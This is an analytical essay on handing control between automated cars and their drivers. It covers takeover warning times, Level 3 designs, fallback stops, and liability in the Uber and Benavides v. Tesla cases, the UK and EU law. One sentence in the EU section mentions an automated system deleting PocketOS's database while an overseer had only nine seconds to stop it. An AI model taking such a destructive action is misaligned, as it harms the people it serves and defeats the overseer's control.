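Hua and colleagues judge that 10 seconds is often enough for a driver who has been doing something undemanding to take back control. A driver absorbed in a difficult task or facing a complicated scene may need longer. In the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues, experimenters' recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because of differences in speed. One team found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

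People's preferences vary even more. Elderly participants in one study preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. Another team tested a two-stage warning, with one signal to get ready and a second to act. Participants liked a gap of 7 seconds between the signals, but with 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task. A longer warning can therefore help some drivers prepare but lead others to continue what they were doing.

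### Adaptive time budgets

An adaptive system would set each driver's warning time by predicting her takeover time and adding a buffer for the manoeuvre. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tried to work out how long this buffer should be.

In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people aged 18 to 72 rode in a car travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. After a ten-minute practice drive, each person took control from the car nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task. The task was to press a button when a moving blue box returned to an earlier position. The request to take control always came 7 seconds before the car would reach a collision scene, and they had to pull out and pass it. Afterwards they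 rated their performance and their fear of an accident, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe. A harder memory task made them less satisfied and more worried, but it did not significantly change their braking, their steering or how much time they wanted. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and those who took over slowly wanted more than those who took over quickly. Liang and colleagues fitted this line to the median takeover times of groups of drivers:

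preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A group that took 2 seconds would want about 7.9 seconds of warning, and a group that took 5 seconds would want about 10.4.

Liang and colleagues concluded that a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds was best for both safety and comfort. The experiment supports this only weakly, because every driver had the same 7-second budget and so had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds only by taking over within 1 to 2 seconds. These drivers may have done better because they were more capable or because the road was empty, and a slower driver given the same buffer might not do as well. The experiment also can't show whether buffers much longer than 6 seconds would be better or worse. Researchers would have to vary the time budget and assign it at random to find out.

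The researchers derived a simple rule from the drivers' preferences. To set the warning time, the car adds 6.35 seconds to the driver's predicted takeover time if that prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Near the boundary, a slower driver can therefore get less warning. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smooth formula, such as the fitted line, would avoid this.

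The rule came closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the time budgets drivers said they wanted, with an average error 13 per cent smaller. That is a modest gain, especially since the rule's two buffers appear to come from the same drivers' answers. No driver experienced an adaptive warning, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't show whether one would prevent crashes.

A working system would also have to predict takeover times while the car is moving. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, sensors in the pedals and steering are well tested for this purpose. Cameras can predict slow responses but are less reliable in poor light or when their view is blocked, and heart-rate monitors are prone to interference. A wrong prediction could make the warning worse than a fixed one. For example, if the system wrongly classified a driver looking at a phone as watching the road,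 it might predict a quick response and shorten the warning when the driver needed more time.

Even a perfect prediction helps only if the car detects its limit early enough to adjust when it warns the driver. When another car suddenly cuts in, the system must immediately request a takeover or act itself. Liang and colleagues therefore intend adaptive budgets mainly for takeovers without great time pressure.

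### Showing who is driving

Level 3 cars use coloured lights to show which mode they are in. Hua and colleagues describe the designs of the first three manufacturers to sell such cars. In a Mercedes-Benz, lights on the steering wheel glow turquoise while the system is driving. When the driver must take back control, the lights turn red, a chime sounds and the driver's seatbelt tightens. BMW also uses turquoise lights on the wheel. Honda's lights, including one on the glovebox, turn orange and blink when the driver must take over.

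The tightening seatbelt is a sensible addition because a driver who is reading will feel it without looking up. The differences between brands are less helpful, because someone who hires a car for a weekend has to learn what its colours mean as well as how its controls work. Hua and colleagues cite an IIHS warning that drivers misinterpret unclear messages.

Lights can't resolve every confusion about what the driver has to do. BMW was the first manufacturer to gain approval for a car with both a Level 2 and a Level 3 system. If the driver thinks the Level 3 system is on when the car is in Level 2, nobody is watching the road. Ford's BlueCruise changes from hands-free to hands-on mode when the driver accelerates past 80 mph, so the driver has to notice that speeding up means she must now put her hands on the wheel.

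Cooperative steering stays on when the driver makes a small correction, so it avoids the trap in the state-machine example. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs and colleagues on systems that yield to a lighter push. These systems hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and feeling this imperfection discourages drivers from relying too much on the automation.

Most buyers would presumably prefer smoother steering, but it may make them less attentive. In another study that the NTSB cites, drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with a manufacturer's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its older one.

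Cooperative steering also helps little when the driver isn't steering. Both Ford cars had it, but the San Antonio driver's hands were off the wheel and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. The benefit that Fuchs and colleagues found applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel. The IIHS survey of owners is more encouraging, but it relied on self-reports.

### Keeping people in practice

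Experiments with repeated takeovers showed that practice makes them faster and safer, at least for a while. But a driver who improves over nine takeovers in an afternoon may lose that improvement over a year in which she never has to take over. To measure how long the benefit lasts, researchers would have to test trained drivers with an unexpected takeover after months of ordinary driving.

Pilots can refresh their skills in simulators, but a car buyer may get only a demonstration at the dealership and a manual. The NTSB treats the demonstration and manual as only a first step, because drivers keep revising their idea of the system as they use it. After a hundred uneventful trips on a straight, quiet motorway, a driver may expect the next one to be uneventful too. The agency did not find unfamiliarity with the system to be a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it investigated.

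This is a good reason to doubt that better explanations alone would prevent such crashes. Experience with the system may even do harm, since Hua and colleagues report that people trust Level 3 systems more after using them. That helps people who were too suspicious, but it is dangerous for those who already trusted the system too much. Training that includes failures should give a more accurate impression of the system than a smooth demonstration drive.

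Bainbridge proposed manual practice to preserve plant operators' skills. It can also preserve drivers' steering and braking skills, but an ordinary drive to work doesn't train them to look up from a screen and understand a scene within seconds. Loss of driving skill is probably a minor problem for owners of the first Level 3 cars, because the system works only in motorway traffic jams and they still do plenty of driving by hand.

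### Stopping without the driver

If nobody responds, the car can end the emergency by putting itself in a safer state. This works even if the driver is asleep or has had a heart attack, but the car needs somewhere safe to stop.

A car that stops in a live lane endangers everyone behind it. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 190 metres to stop from 130 km/h, but only about 65 metres from 60 km/h. Stopping in the lane is therefore much easier to defend in a slow traffic jam, where the cars behind are already braking, than on an open motorway at night.

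The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes show how dangerous it is to stop in a motorway lane. An automated car that stops there as a fallback could become an obstacle that another automated car is designed to ignore, because of rules like Ford's for stationary vehicles.

BlueCruise has a similar fallback. If the driver ignores every alert, the car slows to 10 km/h when it detects lane markings and there is no vehicle ahead, or stops when it can't detect the markings. On a motorway, a car moving at 10 km/h is almost as dangerous to following traffic as a stopped one.

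Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually better than stopping in the lane, but the car, which may already have a fault, has to find a gap in each lane it crosses and a free stretch of shoulder. Karakaya describes an intermediate step proposed in a white paper by 11 companies, including BMW and Intel. A car that could normally drive at 130 km/h would slow to 80 km/h and continue with reduced abilities, stopping in its lane only as a last resort. This suits a partial fault, such as a sensor that has lost some of its range, but a car that can no longer detect the road has to stop soon, wherever it is.

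Automatic braking that reacts sooner to stationary cars would also reduce the need for a handoff. The NTSB judged that the conditions of both Ford crashes were probably beyond what the cars' emergency braking could handle, but within the scope of a new US standard, FMVSS 127. Since 2024, Euro NCAP has tested how cruise control responds to other vehicles, including stationary ones approached at up to 130 km/h. Better braking would protect people in stopped cars whether or not the driver behind was watching.

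### Level 3 cars on the market

Hua and colleagues report that three manufacturers had sold Level 3 systems by August 2025. The list may have changed since.

| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sold | Japan, 2021 | Germany, 2022, then California and Nevada | Germany, 2024 |
| Cars | Legend | S-Class and EQS | 7 Series |
| Top speed at launch | About 50 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
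| Time to take over | Undisclosed, perhaps 5 to 10 seconds | 10 seconds | Probably up to 10 seconds |
| If nobody responds | Moves to the outer lane or shoulder if there is one, and stops | Stops in its lane and calls the emergency services | Stops in its lane |

All three manufacturers designed their systems for traffic jams, although the UN regulation now allows 130 km/h. Low speed makes nearly every part of the remedy easier, because the car can stop in a short distance and the traffic behind is slow too. A faster system would be more useful to its owner, but it would have to detect obstacles much further away and would need somewhere safer to stop than the middle of a motorway.

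Approval of Level 3 systems varies by country. The United States has no federal regulation for them, so Mercedes-Benz needed permission from individual states, and in April 2025 it was the only company selling a Level 3 car there. In China, nine brands had announced licences to test Level 3 cars on public roads, but not yet to sell them.

The crash record so far is weak evidence of whether these cars are safe. Hua and colleagues found no crash involving the Mercedes-Benz or BMW system in NHTSA's public reports up to June 2025. But BMW sold its system only in Germany, so American reports would not cover it. Mercedes-Benz's clean record is slightly stronger evidence, but it covers only two states and speeds up to 40 mph, and analysts can't calculate a crash rate without mileage figures.

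## Laws and court rulings on who must act

The driver of a Level 3 car may look away from the road while it drives itself, so she needs to know who is legally responsible if it hits somebody. Traffic law traditionally treats the person behind the wheel as the driver, because until recently nobody else could steer or brake. Lawmakers have begun to recognize that the person in the driver's seat isn't always driving, but only for some systems. For other systems, prosecutors and juries decide who was responsible after somebody has been hurt.

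### The moral crumple zone

In a crash, a car's crumple zone absorbs force that would otherwise reach the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what it did. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology. Elish thought this could happen by accident as well as by design.

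One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. They switched off pumps that the automatic system had started, and over a third of the core melted. Early news coverage blamed human error, but managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and the poor control room design had misled the operators.

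The operators had plenty of control in one sense, since the damage would have been much smaller if they had left the pumps running, but they lacked accurate information. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) says that philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible only if her actions contributed to the harm and she understood the situation well enough. Elish's definition emphasises control, but her own example is mainly about knowledge.

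### The prosecution of the Uber operator

When Elish wrote, prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. An Arizona prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company.

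Fox News (2023) reported that Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used. If so, Uber may share some blame for the distraction, but she was still not watching the road.

The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The car's alert came too late for anyone to act on. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to respond. Her case is therefore not a clear example of someone being punished for what they could not prevent.

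The idea of a crumple zone better fits how blame was distributed overall. Uber had removed the second operator and disabled Volvo's emergency braking, but the only person convicted was the operator in the driver's seat.

Vasquez's guilty plea to endangerment left open whether she caused the death. To convict her of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove that she did. Endangerment concerns the risk a person creates, so her conviction does not depend on whether an attentive operator would have prevented the death.

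### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He had been pressing the accelerator, and the car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph, above the 45 mph speed limit. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

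McGee settled separately, and the case against Tesla went to trial in a federal court in Miami. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) describes two claims of defective design that the judge allowed the jury to hear. One was that drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla told drivers to use it only on divided motorways without cross traffic, but the car did not enforce this.

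The other claim was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. If a driver ignored enough warnings, the car disabled Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had lost Autopilot this way 23 times in three months, including once on the trip that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this argument speculative. The 23 lockouts were evidence against both McGee, who had ample notice that he was supposed to watch the road, and Tesla, whose method of making him do so had repeatedly failed.

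Marquette Law School (2025) reported that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the compensation before it was reduced to account for McGee's share.

| Part of the award | Amount (million dollars) |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | 59 |
| Compensation for Angulo | 70 |
| Tesla's 33 per cent of that compensation | 42.57 |
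| Punitive damages against Tesla | 200 |
| Total Tesla owes | 242.57 |

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. The victims' side replied that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla argued that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

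The punitive damages look especially open to challenge. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), four business groups supporting Tesla argue that the limit applies only to Tesla's share of the compensation, which would allow $127.71 million. If the court accepts this argument but rejects all the others, Tesla will owe about $170 million in total. The groups also cite *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeal court rejected a claim for punitive damages, partly because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

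The verdict is evidence against a simple version of Elish's argument, since the jury blamed the driver most and still held the manufacturer liable. Civil courts can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court must decide whether the defendant is guilty. It may also have mattered that Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

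### Britain: immunity until the transition period ends

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives immunity from prosecution to some people in the driver's seat of cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A Level 2 car cannot meet this requirement, so its driver gets no immunity.

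While an authorised car's self-driving feature is on, a person who is in a position to drive the car but is not driving it is the "user-in-charge". She does not commit an offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously. The company responsible for the feature answers to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend the authorisation. The user-in-charge must be fit to take over, and she remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

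Her immunity ends when she takes control, or when the transition period runs out after the car issues a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request. Until then, she is protected if the car runs a red light. The Act does not fix the number of seconds, but the period must be long enough for her to prepare and take over, and the car must be able to cope safely if she does nothing. UN Regulation 157 normally gives drivers at least 10 seconds.

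Under this rule, the user keeps her immunity if the system fails without issuing a demand. The rule also requires less of her than SAE International, which expects a Level 3 user to respond to obvious faults such as a blown tyre. Under the Act, such a fault ends her immunity only if it triggers a demand.

Responding quickly could put a user at a legal disadvantage. If she takes the wheel two seconds after the demand, she loses her immunity at once, although she may still be working out where the other cars are. If she waits, she keeps it for longer. A court deciding whether she drove carelessly would compare her with a competent and careful driver, and could take a difficult handoff into account.

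Under a separate 2018 law, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Unlike the Benavides family, victims therefore don't have to spend years proving a defect. The 2024 Act also restricts marketing that could mislead drivers into thinking a car can drive itself. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet had to rule on when a user's immunity ended.

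### The EU: what an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't give the overseer immunity. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect faults or unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
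- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 covers, for example, AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. It does not apply directly to cars or airliners, which have their own EU safety rules, or to military systems. The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

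Some of these abilities are much easier to provide than others. An engineer can test whether a stop button works, but telling people about overreliance may not prevent it. The pilots who obeyed a false engine alert insisted that they would never do so. For most systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Keeping the checks separate is sensible, because a second crew member did not protect pilots from automation bias.

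The article also sets no minimum time for intervening. An overseer could have a working stop button but only nine seconds to use it, as in the deletion of PocketOS's database. A company that blamed her for not pressing it in time would be using her as a moral crumple zone.

### The United States: the driver remains responsible

The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 (partial driving automation) systems as a whole. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet existing federal standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. State traffic laws generally still treat the person using a Level 2 system as the driver.

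The NTSB criticised this position after investigating the two Ford BlueCruise crashes. It noted that the lack of a federal standard let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using the hands-free system. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that manufacturers were left to create and test to their own standards. She added that a car could earn five stars in the US government's safety ratings without any technology to prevent collisions.

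In letters in April, NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation for comprehensive guidelines on Level 2 systems. These would cover how the systems work with emergency braking and driver monitoring, how designers keep drivers engaged and limit misuse, and how fast cars may go with the automation on. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require cars to record warnings, system faults and whether the automation was available. It closed its related requests for data from 2017, classing the response to them as unacceptable. Board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership", Shepardson reported.

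According to WardsAuto, Ford replied that alcohol impairment was a factor in the two crashes and that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Alcohol does not explain the Ford driver's inattention in San Antonio, where the NTSB found that the impaired driver was the one in the stopped Honda. A system can also work as designed and still leave a driver with a task she is likely to fail at.

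| | UK Automated Vehicles Act | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | US position on Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Cars authorised as self-driving | High-risk AI, but not cars directly | Cars with partial automation |
| Must the person monitor? | No, but she must be able to respond to a demand | Yes, as the risk and context require | Yes, throughout |
| Protection for the person | Immunity for how the car drives | None from prosecution, but a right design should let her intervene | None specific to automation |
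| When the person must act | By the end of the transition period | When the system malfunctions or its output is wrong | Whenever the road requires it |
| Main duty on the company | A car that drives safely and legally | A system that people can understand, override and stop | General safety standards, and recalls for defects |

### When overseers feel responsible

Laws that require human oversight often assume that the overseer will take responsibility for the result. Faas and colleagues tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when software restricts their choices. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the responses of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. A sound signalled an emergency, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject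 them all.

Participants could select six, four, two or one of the actions, depending on their group. The software greyed out the rest as unsafe. It always left the correct action available in the first nine flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

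People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had less influence over the crash and less knowledge of it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly among the four groups. According to the abstract, neither did ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but according to the results section, those ratings differed significantly between the groups with one and six actions.

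Restricting people to one action also made them faster and more accurate, while allowing two or four gave no significant improvement over six. The restriction that most improved safety therefore also most weakened the overseer's sense of responsibility. People with one action could still reject it, but participants in all groups rarely rejected every option.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people continue to feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. But on the last flight, where no choice could have prevented the crash, people who had several buttons still felt more responsible than people who had one. This suggests the more troubling explanation that having options may be enough to make someone feel responsible, even if all of them would fail. The researchers also warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices".

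The study measured what people felt after a simulated crash that harmed nobody, and probably few of them had experience overseeing drones. It can't show whether feeling responsible made them more careful, or whether other people would have blamed them.

### Whether the driver or the manufacturer should pay

Keeping drivers liable gives them a reason to pay attention. McGee could have left his phone on the floor. The business groups supporting Tesla argue that nobody needs a warning about the danger of speeding through a junction without looking. They also fear that manufacturers would leave out safety features if they had to pay for every reckless use of them.

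The threat of liability can affect whether a driver picks up a phone, but it does less to prevent lapses by a driver who is trying to watch the road. It may not even deter deliberate inattention. McGee lost Autopilot 23 times, a more immediate penalty than a lawsuit, and kept ignoring the warnings. The worry about losing safety features is more persuasive for automatic emergency braking, which has been shown to prevent rear-end crashes, than for partial automation, in which IIHS has looked for benefits and found none.

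The case for making the manufacturer pay is that it chooses the design and can improve every car at once. A plaintiffs' lawyers' association argues that liability creates an incentive to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Suppose a better attention check costs $50 per car and prevents one crash as costly as McGee's for every million cars. With compensation of $129 million, the check prevents $129 of harm per car, so it is worth fitting. But the manufacturer saves nothing by fitting it if the driver pays all the compensation, and saves only about $43 per car if it pays a third itself, which is less than the $50 cost.

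Adding the punitive damages raises the manufacturer's saving to about $243 per car, nearly twice the harm prevented. This supports the business groups' concern that very large awards could make companies too cautious. They also point out that juries judge designs with hindsight, and that some remedies create new risks. For instance, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and cause a crash behind it.

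That is a reasonable objection to requiring such braking in 2019, but a weaker defence of Tesla's other choices. The business groups argue that camera monitoring and limits on where drivers could use Autopilot were not industry custom at the time. But General Motors had sold Super Cruise with both features since 2017, so they were technically possible.

The groups would prefer that engineers and safety regulators, rather than juries, judge designs. Their position would be more convincing if regulators had set a standard for Tesla to meet. Without one, a manufacturer that complies with "industry standards" may largely be following standards that manufacturers chose themselves.
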